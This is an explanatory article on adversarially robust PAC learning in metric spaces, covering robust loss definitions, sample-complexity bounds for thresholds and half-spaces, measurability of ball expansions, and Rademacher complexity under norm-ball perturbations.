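# Adversarial PAC learning in metric spaces: ball-shaped perturbations, learnability and the number of examples needed

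## What does it mean to learn a classifier that is robust within a ball?

Adversarially robust PAC learning is a branch of statistical learning theory that studies classifiers that must label a test point correctly even after an adversary has moved it by a distance of at most r. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The PAC framework goes back to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in the 1970s and Leslie Valiant in 1984. Its central question is how many random examples a learning algorithm needs before its output does nearly as well as the best classifier in some fixed collection. Robust PAC learning studies the same question, but counts a mistake whenever the adversary can make the classifier mislabel the point.

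The points to classify belong to a metric space: a set with a distance between any two points. Distance is symmetric, is zero only between a point and itself, and obeys the triangle inequality (a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct way). The closed ball B(x, r) holds every point at distance at most r from x. An unknown distribution D produces examples, each of them a point x with a label y, either 0 or 1. In an illustration from Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, x is a medical image and y records whether it shows a certain abnormality. Learning and testing then go like this:

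1. The learner receives m examples, drawn independently from D. The adversary does not touch them.
2. Knowing the metric and r, the learner outputs a classifier h, a rule that gives every point of the space a label.
3. D produces a fresh example (x, y), and the adversary replaces x with any point z in B(x, r).
4. The classifier labels z. It errs if h(z) differs from y, the label of the original point.

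The learner must perform nearly as well as the best classifier in a hypothesis class H, a set of classifiers fixed in advance, such as all neural networks of a given architecture.

Thresholds on the real line are a simple example. The threshold classifier with parameter t gives x the label 1 if x ≥ t and 0 otherwise. Let D put half its probability on the point −1 with label 0, and half on the point 1 with label 1. With no adversary, every t in (−1, 1] has zero error. Now suppose the adversary can move points by up to 0.5, and take t = 0.8. The adversary can move the point 1 to 0.7, which the classifier labels 0, so the classifier's error rises from 0 to 1/2.

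### Where the question came from

Research on such attacks began with spam filters and malware detectors (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*). It became a large field after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" for slightly altered images that a network misclassifies. They started from an image that the network classified correctly and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a chosen wrong label. They always found one, and the altered image was hard to tell from the original by eye.

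Random noise did far less harm than optimised changes. On handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, while optimised changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero. This is a good reason for the theory to measure error at the worst point in the ball rather than at a typical one. Szegedy and colleagues spelled out the assumption that made these failures surprising: a tiny change to an image does not normally change what the image shows, so a good classifier should keep giving the same answer within a small enough radius.

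For years, new defences and stronger attacks then followed one another. *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018) called this an arms race and proposed studying the limits of what a learner can achieve instead. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network fitted its training images fully, even under attack. On new images it was right about 87% of the time without an attack and only 47% with one. Well-tuned networks of this kind rarely overfit much on ordinary accuracy, so the result suggested that robustness might take more data, and how much more is a question for learning theory.

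Learning a robust classifier is still difficult in practice. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compared four strong robust classifiers on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet. The best classified 79.7% correctly when the photographs were unaltered and 62.3% under attack. The attacks had a radius of 4/255 in the max norm, which measures the distance between two images by the largest change to any single pixel value, so every value could shift by up to 4 steps on the usual 255-step scale. RobustBench, the public leaderboard from which *VanillaBench* (2026) takes its robust models, uses the same radius for ImageNet. For CIFAR-10 it uses 8/255 in the max norm, or 0.5 in Euclidean distance.

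### Learning without an adversary

If nobody moves the test point, the risk of a classifier is the probability that it mislabels a random example drawn from a distribution D. A learner PAC-learns H if, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, there is a finite number m such that m examples are enough for every D. Enough means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner outputs a classifier whose risk is at most ε above that of the best member of H. The δ allows for an unlucky sample and the ε for some remaining inaccuracy. The sample complexity is the smallest m that is enough for some learner.

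Theorists treat the realizable and agnostic settings separately. In the realizable setting, some member of H has zero risk. The agnostic setting drops this assumption, and the learner competes with the best member of H, which may itself make errors.

The two settings differ in how fast the number of examples grows as ε shrinks. In the realizable setting, suppose the class has N classifiers and the learner outputs any one that makes no errors on the sample. A classifier with risk above ε makes no errors on m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). At most N classifiers have risk above ε, so the probability that at least one of them makes no errors is at most N·e^(−εm). This is at most δ once m reaches (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε. In the agnostic setting, a single error doesn't rule a classifier out. The learner may have to tell a risk of 0.30 from a risk of 0.31 by comparing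 error rates on the sample, which fluctuate by about 1/√m. Getting the fluctuation below ε takes on the order of 1/ε² examples.

For an infinite class such as the thresholds, ln N is infinite, so the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d replaces it. A class shatters a set of points if its members can label the set in every possible way, and d is the size of the largest set it shatters. Thresholds have d = 1, because they can give a single point either label, but no threshold labels the smaller of two points 1 and the larger 0. Half-spaces in p dimensions, the classifiers that divide the space with a flat boundary, have d = p + 1. A class is PAC learnable exactly when d is finite.

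In the realizable setting the sample complexity is of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, proved the upper bound and so removed a logarithmic factor that had separated it from the known lower bounds for decades. Those lower bounds come with explicit constants: for ε up to 1/8 and δ up to 1/100, no learner can do with fewer examples than the larger of (d − 1)/(32ε) and ((1 − ε)/ε)·ln(1/δ). So even for thresholds, an error of 1% with 99% confidence takes at least 456 examples on the worst distribution. (The bad case is easy to picture. D hides slightly more than 1% of its probability at one point, and a smaller sample is too likely to miss it.)

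In the agnostic setting the order is (d + log(1/δ))/ε². Leaving δ and the constants aside, d = 10 and ε = 0.01 give 1,000 in the first setting and 100,000 in the second. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, settled what happens in between. Write opt for the lowest risk in the class. Their learner's risk exceeds opt by at most a constant times

√(opt · (d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m,

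and no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. At opt = 0 only the second term remains, which is the realizable rate. When opt is a fixed positive number the square root dominates, and the 1/ε² returns.

### Robust loss and robust risk

With the adversary back, the standard robust loss of a classifier h on an example (x, y) is

1 if h(z) ≠ y for some z in B(x, r), and 0 otherwise.

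Nearly all the theory uses this loss, although there are other ways to define it. A classifier incurs the loss if it is wrong at x, or if it is right at x but predicts a different label somewhere in the ball. The robust risk R(h, r) is the expected robust loss on a random example, and it is never below the ordinary risk because x lies in its own ball. We write opt(r) for the infimum of the robust risk over H, which no member of H need attain. The PAC definition stays the same, with robust risk in place of ordinary risk. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's output must have robust risk at most opt(r) + ε, and "realizable" now means that some member of H has zero robust risk.

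Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, gave these definitions for arbitrary perturbation sets, where any rule can determine which points an adversary may substitute for a given point. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, argued for balls in a metric space, because comparing the sizes of perturbations requires a distance. With a suitable metric, balls still cover many kinds of perturbations.

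At r = 0 the ball B(x, 0) contains only x, so robust risk equals ordinary risk and everything in the previous subsection applies unchanged. The number of examples needed to cover all perturbation sets therefore can't be below the ordinary lower bounds. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) uses this observation to show that its upper bounds are optimal. In the realizable setting, it proves that on the order of d/ε examples suffice whatever the perturbation sets, as *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) had proved slightly earlier.

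In the threshold example with r = 0.5, the ball around −1 is the interval [−1.5, −0.5] and the ball around 1 is [0.5, 1.5]. A threshold t labels every point in the first ball 0 exactly when t > −0.5, and every point in the second ball 1 exactly when t ≤ 0.5. So the thresholds with zero robust risk are those in (−0.5, 0.5].

At r = 1 the balls are [−2, 0] and [0, 2], and both contain the point 0. Whichever label a classifier gives to 0, the adversary can move one of the two test points there and cause an error. No threshold is robust any more, and neither is any other classifier, however complicated: the robust risk is at least 1/2, and t = 0 attains that value. (The balls have to be closed for this. Open balls of radius 1 leave out their boundary, so neither would contain 0, and t = 0 would be perfectly robust.)

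The problem is realizable at r = 0.5 but not at r = 1, even though the data are the same, the labels have no noise, and the threshold at 0 separates the two points with a margin. In ordinary learning, a best risk above zero indicates noisy labels or a class that cannot express the right rule. In robust learning, it can also occur because balls around points with different labels overlap, and a richer class does not remove that risk.

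### Minimising the robust error on the sample

The obvious learning method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses the member of H with the fewest errors on the sample. The number of examples it needs is of the optimal order in the agnostic setting. In the realizable setting, it needs at most (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples, up to a constant factor, as Vapnik and, independently, Anselm Blumer and co-workers showed in the 1980s. Robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM) uses the ball of radius r around each training point and chooses the member of H that makes a robust error on the fewest training points.

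RERM is the idealised form of adversarial training, the most successful practical defence. In adversarial training, a program repeatedly looks for a harmful perturbation of each training image and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error on the perturbed version. Both steps are approximate, so the program may miss the worst point in the ball or settle on a network that is not the best in the class. RERM assumes that both steps are exact, so whether it learns is purely a question about data. If it does well on the sample but badly on new examples, a better optimiser will not help.

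In the threshold example with r = 0.5, if the sample contains both points, the thresholds with zero robust error on the sample are exactly those in (−0.5, 0.5], and RERM must choose one of them. If all m examples are copies of the point 1, every t ≤ 0.5 has zero robust error on the sample, so RERM may choose t = −3, which has robust risk 1/2. A sample misses one of the two points with probability 2^(1−m), which is below 1% when m = 8.

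RERM is a proper learner, meaning that its output always belongs to H. An improper learner may output any classifier, but its performance is still compared only with that of members of H. The usual improper construction trains several members of H on different parts of the sample and takes their majority vote. The majority vote of an odd number of thresholds is the median threshold, so voting adds nothing new. But a majority vote of intervals may not be an interval. For example, if three classifiers give the label 1 on [0, 3], [0, 1] and [2, 3], their majority gives the label 1 on [0, 1] and [2, 3] but not in between.

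In ordinary learning, allowing the learner to output a classifier outside the class helps little. Every class of finite VC dimension has a proper learner, and an improper learner reduces the number of examples needed in the realizable setting by at most a factor of log(1/ε). In robust learning, this freedom can determine whether a class is learnable at all, since Montasser and colleagues constructed a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly.

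### Two effects of the radius

Increasing the radius never lowers the lowest achievable robust risk. If r is at most s, then B(x, r) lies inside B(x, s), so every example on which h commits a robust error at radius r is also one at radius s. Hence R(h, r) ≤ R(h, s) for each h, and taking the lowest value over the class on both sides gives opt(r) ≤ opt(s). Cullina and colleagues proved this for any two adversaries where one has all the options of the other. They distinguished this result from their main question, which was about the gap between the learner's risk and opt(r) and the number of examples needed to close it. The nesting of the balls does not answer that question, because the learner's risk and opt(r) can both rise as r grows, and either may rise more.

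The threshold example is small enough to work out both effects in full. The last column of the table gives the number of examples after which RERM reaches the lowest robust risk with probability at least 99%, even with worst-case tie-breaking.

| Radius r | Thresholds with the lowest robust risk | opt(r) | Examples RERM needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 < t ≤ 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 < t ≤ 0.5 | 0 | 8 |
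| 0.9 | −0.1 < t ≤ 0.1 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | all | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1.5 | t ≤ −0.5 or t > 0.5 | 1/2 | 1 |

As r grows to 0.9, fewer thresholds are robust, but the learner needs no more data to find one, because seeing both points is still enough. At r = 1 every threshold has robust risk exactly 1/2, so none is robust, and the learner matches the best of them without any data. At r = 1.5 the thresholds that were robust at r = 0.5 have robust risk 1, the worst in the class, because the boundary of each now runs through both balls. The best choice is a threshold far off to one side, which in effect gives every point the same label, and RERM needs only one example to choose such a threshold.

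These counts are for one easy distribution. Sample complexity is the number of examples needed on the hardest distribution for the class at the given radius, and there an error of 1% requires the 456 examples computed above even when r = 0.

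## How can adversarial loss on balls be defined, and what do balls rule out?

Under the standard robust loss, a classifier must give the moved point z the label of the original point x. If the correct labels of x and z differ, even a classifier that labels every point correctly incurs a loss. Researchers have therefore proposed other losses, and "robust" can refer to any of them.

To compare the losses, suppose a true concept c labels every point correctly, so every example has the form (x, c(x)). *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the definitions of adversarial loss in the literature by what they compare h(z) with.

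| Loss | Equals 1 if some z in B(x, r) has |
|---|---|
| Corrupted instance, or constant in the ball | h(z) ≠ c(x) |
| Error region, or exact in the ball | h(z) ≠ c(z) |
| Prediction change, or margin loss | h(z) ≠ h(x) |

The corrupted-instance loss is the standard robust loss. The names "constant in the ball" and "exact in the ball" come from *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019).

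Let c and h both be the threshold at 0, and take x = 0.3 and r = 0.5, so the ball is [−0.2, 0.8]. The adversary can move x to −0.1, where h predicts 0. The corrupted-instance loss is 1 because c(0.3) = 1. The margin loss is also 1 because h's prediction has changed. But the exact-in-the-ball loss is 0 because h equals c everywhere, including at −0.1, where the correct label is 0.

The losses can also disagree in the opposite direction. With the same c, x and r, let h be the threshold at −1. Then h predicts 1 on the whole ball, so the corrupted-instance loss and the margin loss are 0. The exact-in-the-ball loss is 1, because h is wrong at −0.1.

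### How far apart the losses can be

Corrupted-instance risk and exact-in-the-ball risk can differ by 1, the largest possible gap. Suppose the points are strings of n bits, and the distance between two strings is the number of positions where they differ (the Hamming distance). A parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits in some chosen set of positions are 1. Flipping any one of the chosen bits changes the label, so at r = 1 the target itself has corrupted-instance risk 1 for every distribution, as Gourdeau and colleagues pointed out. Its exact-in-the-ball risk is 0.

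Diochnos and colleagues studied a case where the exact-in-the-ball loss is more pessimistic. A monotone conjunction outputs 1 if all the bits in some chosen set are 1. Suppose the strings are uniformly random with n = 100 bits, and the target uses 20 of them. Only about one string in a million has label 1, so a sample of a few thousand most likely contains none. The classic algorithm FIND-S starts from the conjunction of all 100 bits and drops a bit only when it is 0 in a string with label 1. With no such strings in the sample, FIND-S returns the conjunction of all 100 bits, which almost always agrees with the target because both are almost always 0.

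Under the corrupted-instance and margin losses, an adversary must make this output predict 1, which means switching on every bit that is off, about 50 of them. Under the exact-in-the-ball loss, it is enough to switch on the target's own bits, about 10 of which are off, because the correct label then becomes 1 while the prediction stays 0. Diochnos and colleagues proved that, in general, the number of flips needed grows with the size of the learned conjunction under the first two losses, and with the size of the smaller of the learned and target conjunctions under the third. A learner can therefore look robust under the first two losses merely because its output is long.

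### Which loss learning theory uses, and why

Both groups prefer the exact-in-the-ball loss, mainly because they think an adversarial example should be a real mistake, and a perfect classifier makes none. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning*, add that if the target belongs to H, some member of H has zero risk under this loss at every radius. Under the corrupted-instance loss, the lowest risk in H can be large even when the target belongs to H.

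A learner sees c only at the sample points, but to evaluate the exact-in-the-ball loss on a training example, it would need the correct labels of all the other points in the ball. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, observed that this loss is not a function of h, x and y alone. Gourdeau and colleagues acknowledge the problem and get around it by letting the learner ask about points of its choice. They also note that the corrupted-instance loss still makes sense in the agnostic setting, where there is no target.

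In the two-point distribution from the previous section, the data lie at −1 and 1, so the targets t = 0 and t = 0.8 label them identically. At r = 0.5 the adversary can move 1 to 0.7, where the two targets disagree. Any classifier is wrong at 0.7 for one of the targets, so its exact-in-the-ball risk for that target is at least 1/2. More data cannot help, because D never produces a point between −1 and 1. Sample bounds for the exact-in-the-ball loss therefore need assumptions about the distribution. The corrupted-instance loss is more workable for learning from random examples alone, and "robust loss" continues to mean that loss here.

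### When the losses coincide

If c(z) = c(x) for every z in B(x, r), the corrupted-instance and exact-in-the-ball losses are equal for every h. If h is also correct at x, the margin loss equals them too. Diochnos and colleagues accept that, for images, it is reasonable to assume c is constant on the ball.

The first condition holds for almost every x exactly when c has zero robust risk. The two losses differ only where c changes within the radius, so the choice between them makes no difference if the problem is realizable and c is the member of H with zero robust risk. Pydi and Jog (2022) note in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that, in Euclidean space, zero robust risk also requires the two classes to lie at least 2r apart.

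### Ordinary error plus margin loss

A classifier h incurs the robust loss on (x, y) if it is wrong at x or if x lies in its margin area, as Ashtiani and colleagues call the set of points with margin loss 1. (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, define margin loss by two points of the ball with different predictions. This comes to the same thing, because x is in its own ball.) Hence

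R(h, r) = P(error) + P(margin) − P(error and margin).

For example, let x be uniform on [−1, 1], let c and h be the thresholds at 0 and 0.2, and let r = 0.1. Then h is wrong on [0, 0.2) and its margin area is [0.1, 0.3), each with probability 0.1. The two overlap on [0.1, 0.2), which has probability 0.05, so the robust risk is 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.15.

The margin area does not depend on the labels, so a learner can estimate its probability from unlabelled points. But Ashtiani and colleagues proved that even a learner given the exact error and margin probability of every member of H may be unable to identify the one with the lowest robust risk. These two values do not determine how much the misclassified points and the margin area overlap. In the example, an error of 0.1 and a margin probability of 0.1 are compatible with any robust risk from 0.1 to 0.2.

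Counting only the correctly labelled points near the boundary removes the overlap. Robust risk is then ordinary risk plus the probability of a point that h labels correctly but lies within r of the other side. In the example, these points form the interval [0.2, 0.3), and the sum is 0.1 + 0.05. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, divide the second term by r and treat it as a kind of perimeter. The points form a strip of width r along the boundary, so dividing by r gives something like the boundary's length, weighted by how much data lies there. Minimising robust risk therefore means accepting some ordinary errors in return for a boundary that is shorter or runs through regions with less data.

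### Open balls, closed balls and measurability

Robust risk is an expected value, and it exists only if the set of examples with loss 1 has a probability. Let A be the set of points that h labels 1. An example (x, 0) has loss 1 exactly when B(x, r) meets A. Because distance is symmetric, this happens exactly when x lies in the ball of radius r around some point of A. The question is then whether the union of all these balls, the expansion of A, is measurable. (For examples with label 1, replace A by its complement.)

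With open balls the answer is always yes, because a union of open sets is open. Bungert and colleagues chose open balls partly for this reason, and Ashtiani and colleagues assume them on uncountable spaces.

A union of closed balls can be much worse. The standard measurable sets are the Borel sets: the open sets and everything that repeated complements and countable unions make from them. Pydi and Jog constructed a Borel set in three-dimensional space whose expansion by closed balls is not Borel:

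1. Take a Borel subset of the square [−r, r]² whose shadow on the first axis is not a Borel set. Such subsets exist.
2. Bend the square into half a cylinder of radius r around that axis. Each point of the bent set is now at distance exactly r from the axis point level with it, and farther from every other axis point.
3. The closed ball around an axis point therefore meets the bent set exactly when the axis point lies in the shadow. So the expansion cuts the axis in the shadow, and it cannot be Borel.

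The remedy is to admit slightly more sets. Pydi and Jog proved that, in a complete metric space with a countable dense subset, the expansion of a Borel set is universally measurable, which means that every probability distribution on the Borel sets extends to it in only one way. These assumptions cover all the usual examples. The extended version of *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2021) withdraws an earlier claim that, in any metric space, the expansion of A is universally measurable whenever A is. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022) proves this stronger claim for Euclidean space.

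Hanneke and Shaeiri, whose bounds cover arbitrary perturbation sets, assume that for every measurable set A, the set of points x whose perturbation set meets A is measurable. Closed balls in three-dimensional space satisfy this assumption if "measurable" means universally measurable, but not if it means Borel. They make similar assumptions about the functions their learner computes, but none about H as a whole, because their proof uses H only on finitely many points.

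Arbitrary perturbation sets require some such assumption, even for thresholds. In an example from Ashtiani and colleagues, M is a non-measurable subset of (0, 1). A point of M may move anywhere in (0, 2), while every other point except 1 must stay on its own side of 1. For the threshold at 1, the margin area is M together with the point 1, so the margin loss has no expected value. The perturbation sets are all open intervals, but they lack symmetry, because a point of M can move to 1.5 while 1.5 cannot move back.

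The choice between open and closed balls rarely changes the risk itself. Pydi and Jog showed that in Euclidean space it makes no difference when the data have a density, because the points at distance exactly r from A have zero volume. For other distributions, the open ball of radius r is the union of the closed balls of smaller radius, so the open-ball risk at r is the limit of the closed-ball risk as the radius rises to r. The two risks differ only where the closed-ball risk jumps, as it did at r = 1 in the threshold example. Since the closed-ball risk never decreases as the radius grows, it has at most countably many jumps.

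Pydi and Jog proved that, for Borel classifiers, some measurable rule that moves each point by at most r achieves the full robust risk. So although the loss takes the worst point of each ball separately, it doesn't overstate the risk from an adversary that has to follow such a rule.

### How little "ball" restricts

Requiring perturbation sets to be balls of a single fixed radius places almost no restriction on them. Given any set of points, suppose each point x belongs to its own perturbation set U(x), and z belongs to U(x) whenever x belongs to U(z). We can define the distance between two different points as 1 if each belongs to the other's set, and as 2 otherwise. The distance from any point to itself is 0.

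This is a metric. Symmetry holds by assumption. The triangle inequality holds because a detour through a third point has two legs of length at least 1, for a total of at least 2, and no direct distance exceeds 2. The closed ball of radius 1 around x consists of x and the points at distance 1, which is U(x), so the perturbation sets are exactly the closed unit balls of this metric.

Balls of a fixed radius rule out asymmetric perturbations, where x can be changed to z but z can't be changed to x. A spammer who can add words to a message but not remove them has perturbation sets of this kind, and a radius that varies from point to point can also produce them. This restriction matters little for lower bounds, because any lower bound for perturbation sets that contain their own point carries over to balls in some metric space. The construction adds a second copy z′ of every point z, keeps all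 the data on the first copies, and puts x and z′ at distance 1 whenever z belongs to U(x). All other distances between different points are 2. The unit ball around x then consists of x and the second copies of the points in U(x). If each classifier in H gives both copies of a point the same label, the VC dimension and the robust losses don't change. A learner for the new problem also solves the old one if we use its labels on the second copies. For example, Ashtiani and colleagues mention that the class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly exists even for balls, with a suitable metric on the real line.

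Any geometric structure therefore has to come from further assumptions, such as a norm. In p-dimensional space with a norm, all balls of radius r are shifted copies of one convex set, and two of them overlap exactly when their centres are at most 2r apart, because the midpoint then lies in both. In the distance-1-or-2 metric, two points at distance 2 may or may not have a third point within distance 1 of both, so their distance does not determine whether an adversary can move both to the same point.

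Another is a bound on the doubling dimension, the base-2 logarithm of the number of half-radius balls needed to cover any ball. In the distance-1-or-2 metric, a ball of radius 1/2 contains only its centre, so covering U(x) takes one such ball per point. A doubling dimension of k therefore limits every perturbation set to at most 2^k points.

Geometry can also matter when a problem involves two radii. By the triangle inequality, B(x, 2r) contains B(z, r) whenever z is in B(x, r), but two arbitrary families of perturbation sets need not satisfy such an inclusion. A small change of radius may still leave the balls unchanged. In the metric whose nonzero distances are all 1 or 2, the ball of radius 1.9 is the same as the ball of radius 1, while the ball of radius 2 is the whole space.

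## When is it enough to minimise the worst-case training error?

RERM is only useful if the robust error on the sample is close to the robust risk. For a single classifier fixed in advance, the law of large numbers ensures this. But RERM chooses its classifier after seeing the sample, and a large class may contain a classifier whose sample error is low only by luck. Uniform convergence makes this unlikely, because it means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample error and the risk differ by at most ε/2 for all members of H at once. The risk of RERM's output is then at most ε/2 above its sample error. That sample error is no higher than the best classifier's, which is at most ε/2 above opt(r). So the risk of RERM's output is at most ε above opt(r).

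Each classifier h has a robust loss function, which assigns 0 or 1 to every example (x, y). These functions form the robust loss class. Cullina and colleagues introduced its VC dimension, v, under the name "adversarial VC dimension". If v is finite, ordinary VC theory implies that RERM learns H with a sample size linear in v, as Montasser and colleagues point out. The ERM bounds for ordinary learning hold with v in place of d, so on the order of (v + log(1/δ))/ε² examples suffice in the agnostic setting, and (v log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε in the realizable setting.

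Without an adversary, v equals d, because once the labels are fixed, each pattern of losses corresponds to exactly one pattern of predictions. An adversary makes the loss at x depend on the predictions in the whole ball around x, and v can then be smaller than, equal to or larger than d.

For thresholds, v is 1 at every radius. The threshold t has robust loss 1 on (x, 1) exactly when t > x − r, and on (x, 0) exactly when t ≤ x + r. Two examples with the same label cannot be shattered, because for one of them, every t that errs on it also errs on the other. For two examples (x₁, 1) and (x₂, 0), some threshold is right on both only if x₂ + r < x₁ − r, and some threshold is wrong on both only if x₁ − r < x₂ + r. These conditions contradict each other, so at least one of the four loss patterns is missing and the pair cannot be shattered.

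### Half-spaces under norm balls

A half-space classifier has a weight vector w and an offset b, and gives x the label 1 if w·x ≥ b. If the true label is 1, the adversary wants to make w·z as small as possible. Moving x by u changes w·x by w·u, and the largest decrease available within radius r is r‖w‖*. Here ‖w‖* is the dual norm of w, the largest value of w·u over all u of norm at most 1. The robust loss is therefore 0

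- on (x, 1) when w·x − b ≥ r‖w‖*,
- on (x, 0) when b − w·x > r‖w‖*.

So the ball only shifts the classifier's threshold by r‖w‖*, where ‖w‖* is the dual norm of the weights, in the direction that makes the example harder to classify correctly. The Euclidean norm is its own dual. The dual of the max norm is the sum of the absolute weights, because the adversary can move every coordinate by r against the sign of its weight. For w = (3, 4) and r = 0.1, the shift is 0.5 for Euclidean balls and 0.7 for max-norm balls.

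Rescaling w and b doesn't change the classifier, so we can assume ‖w‖* = 1, which makes the shift exactly r for every half-space. Cullina and colleagues used this to prove that v = p + 1, the ordinary VC dimension, for every norm and every radius. The upper bound goes as follows (points exactly at distance r from the boundary count as errors here):

1. Take any p + 2 examples. Let sᵢ be w·xᵢ − b if the i-th label is 1, and b − w·xᵢ if it is 0. The robust loss on the i-th example is 0 exactly when sᵢ > r.
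2. The vector (s₁, …, sₚ₊₂) depends linearly on the p + 1 numbers in w and b. Its possible values therefore lie in a subspace of dimension at most p + 1, and some nonzero vector u is perpendicular to all of them: Σuᵢsᵢ = 0 for every half-space.
3. Flip the sign of u if necessary so that Σuᵢ ≥ 0. At least one uᵢ is then positive.
4. Suppose some half-space had loss 0 exactly on the examples with uᵢ > 0. Then sᵢ − r would be positive on those examples and at most 0 on the others, so Σuᵢ(sᵢ − r) would be positive. But this sum equals −rΣuᵢ, which is at most 0.

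So one loss pattern never occurs, and half-spaces cannot shatter any set of p + 2 examples. The lower bound uses p + 1 points that half-spaces shatter in the ordinary sense, spread out until every labelling leaves a gap between the two classes that is wider than the balls.

The dimension v can even fall. It drops by the number of independent directions along which the adversary can move points without limit. For example, if a classifier uses 100 measurements and an attacker can set 10 of them to any value, v is 91 instead of 101. This is because any half-space that gives weight to one of those 10 measurements errs on every example.

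The proof also works if the radius differs from example to example, with r replaced by rᵢ and the sign of u chosen so that Σuᵢrᵢ ≥ 0. Proper learning can fail, however, if the perturbation sets differ in shape. In *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance*, Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) studied half-spaces in two or more dimensions whose boundary passes within a fixed distance of the origin. They constructed perturbation sets, pieced together from patches of spheres, for which no proper learner succeeds. They concede that such sets are unlikely to represent any practical attack, but the example shows that whether a proper learner can succeed depends on the perturbation sets as well as on the simplicity of the hypothesis class.

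### Linear scores and the dimension of the space

Although the VC dimension of half-spaces doesn't change, robust accuracy was much harder to carry over to new images in the experiment of Schmidt and colleagues. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018) looked for an explanation in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, using a measure that depends on the size of the weights as well as their number.

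The labels are +1 and −1, and the classifier predicts the sign of a score f(x) = w·x. The Rademacher complexity of a class of scores measures how well the class can fit random noise. Each training example xᵢ gets a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability. The complexity is the average, over these signs, of the largest value of (1/m)Σσᵢf(xᵢ) over all f in the class.

To use it, replace the 0/1 loss with a margin loss, which falls steadily from 1 to 0 as y·f(x) rises from 0 to a chosen margin ρ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class then has robust risk at most

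(average robust margin loss on the sample) + (2/ρ)·(robust Rademacher complexity) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)).

Robust complexity replaces the score with the worst value of y·f in the ball. For linear scores this value is y(w·x) − r‖w‖*, by the same calculation as for half-spaces. The adversary therefore adds −r‖w‖*·(1/m)Σσᵢ to the quantity maximised over the class. In this term, a large ‖w‖* helps to fit the noise only when the signs σᵢ sum to a negative number, so on average the term increases the complexity by at most r/(2√m) times the largest ‖w‖* in the class.

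How large ‖w‖* can get depends on how the class limits its weights. Let the ℓₐ norm of w be (Σ|wⱼ|ᵃ)^(1/a), and suppose the class contains all w with ℓₐ norm at most W, while the adversary's balls use the ℓ_b norm. The extra term is then at most

r · W · max(p^(1 − 1/a − 1/b), 1) / (2√m).

Yin and colleagues proved a bound of this form for the max norm (b = ∞). *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) proved this one for all norms. It also showed that the robust complexity is at least the ordinary complexity and at least the extra term divided by √2. The upper and lower bounds therefore differ by a factor of at most 1 + √2, or about 2.4, so no later analysis can improve this estimate by more than that.

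The table gives the factor max(p^(1 − 1/a − 1/b), 1), with values for p = 3,072, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image.

| Norm of the adversary's balls | Limit on the sum of absolute weights (a = 1) | Limit on the Euclidean norm (a = 2) | Limit on the largest weight (a = ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max norm | 1 | √p ≈ 55 | p = 3,072 |
| Euclidean norm | 1 | 1 | √p ≈ 55 |

The dependence on dimension disappears exactly when 1/a + 1/b ≥ 1. For max-norm attacks, this requires a limit on the sum of the weights' absolute values. In experiments on handwritten digits, Yin and colleagues found that penalising this sum reduced the gap between robust training error and robust test error for linear classifiers, and that the gap grew with the dimension.

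However, a weight vector with p equal entries and Euclidean norm 1 has an absolute sum of √p, so a class that includes it needs W = √p, and the factor returns. Limiting W helps when a few coordinates are enough to classify well.

The VC and Rademacher results are compatible. The VC bound for half-spaces already contains p without an adversary, and the adversary adds nothing to it. The ordinary Rademacher bound with a Euclidean limit contains the lengths of the data vectors but no explicit p, so the √p term added by the adversary introduces a new dependence on p.

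How much the extra term matters depends on the data. Suppose the pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5, the Euclidean norm of the weights is bounded, and the radius r is the usual 8/255 in the max norm. The data vectors have a typical length of 0.5√p, so the ordinary complexity also grows like √p, and the perturbations add less than 5% to it. The extra term becomes substantial when the data vectors are short compared with r√p, for instance when only 10 of the 3,072 coordinates are nonzero. The term is therefore too small to explain a large loss of robust accuracy on new images for linear classifiers trained on ordinary photographs.

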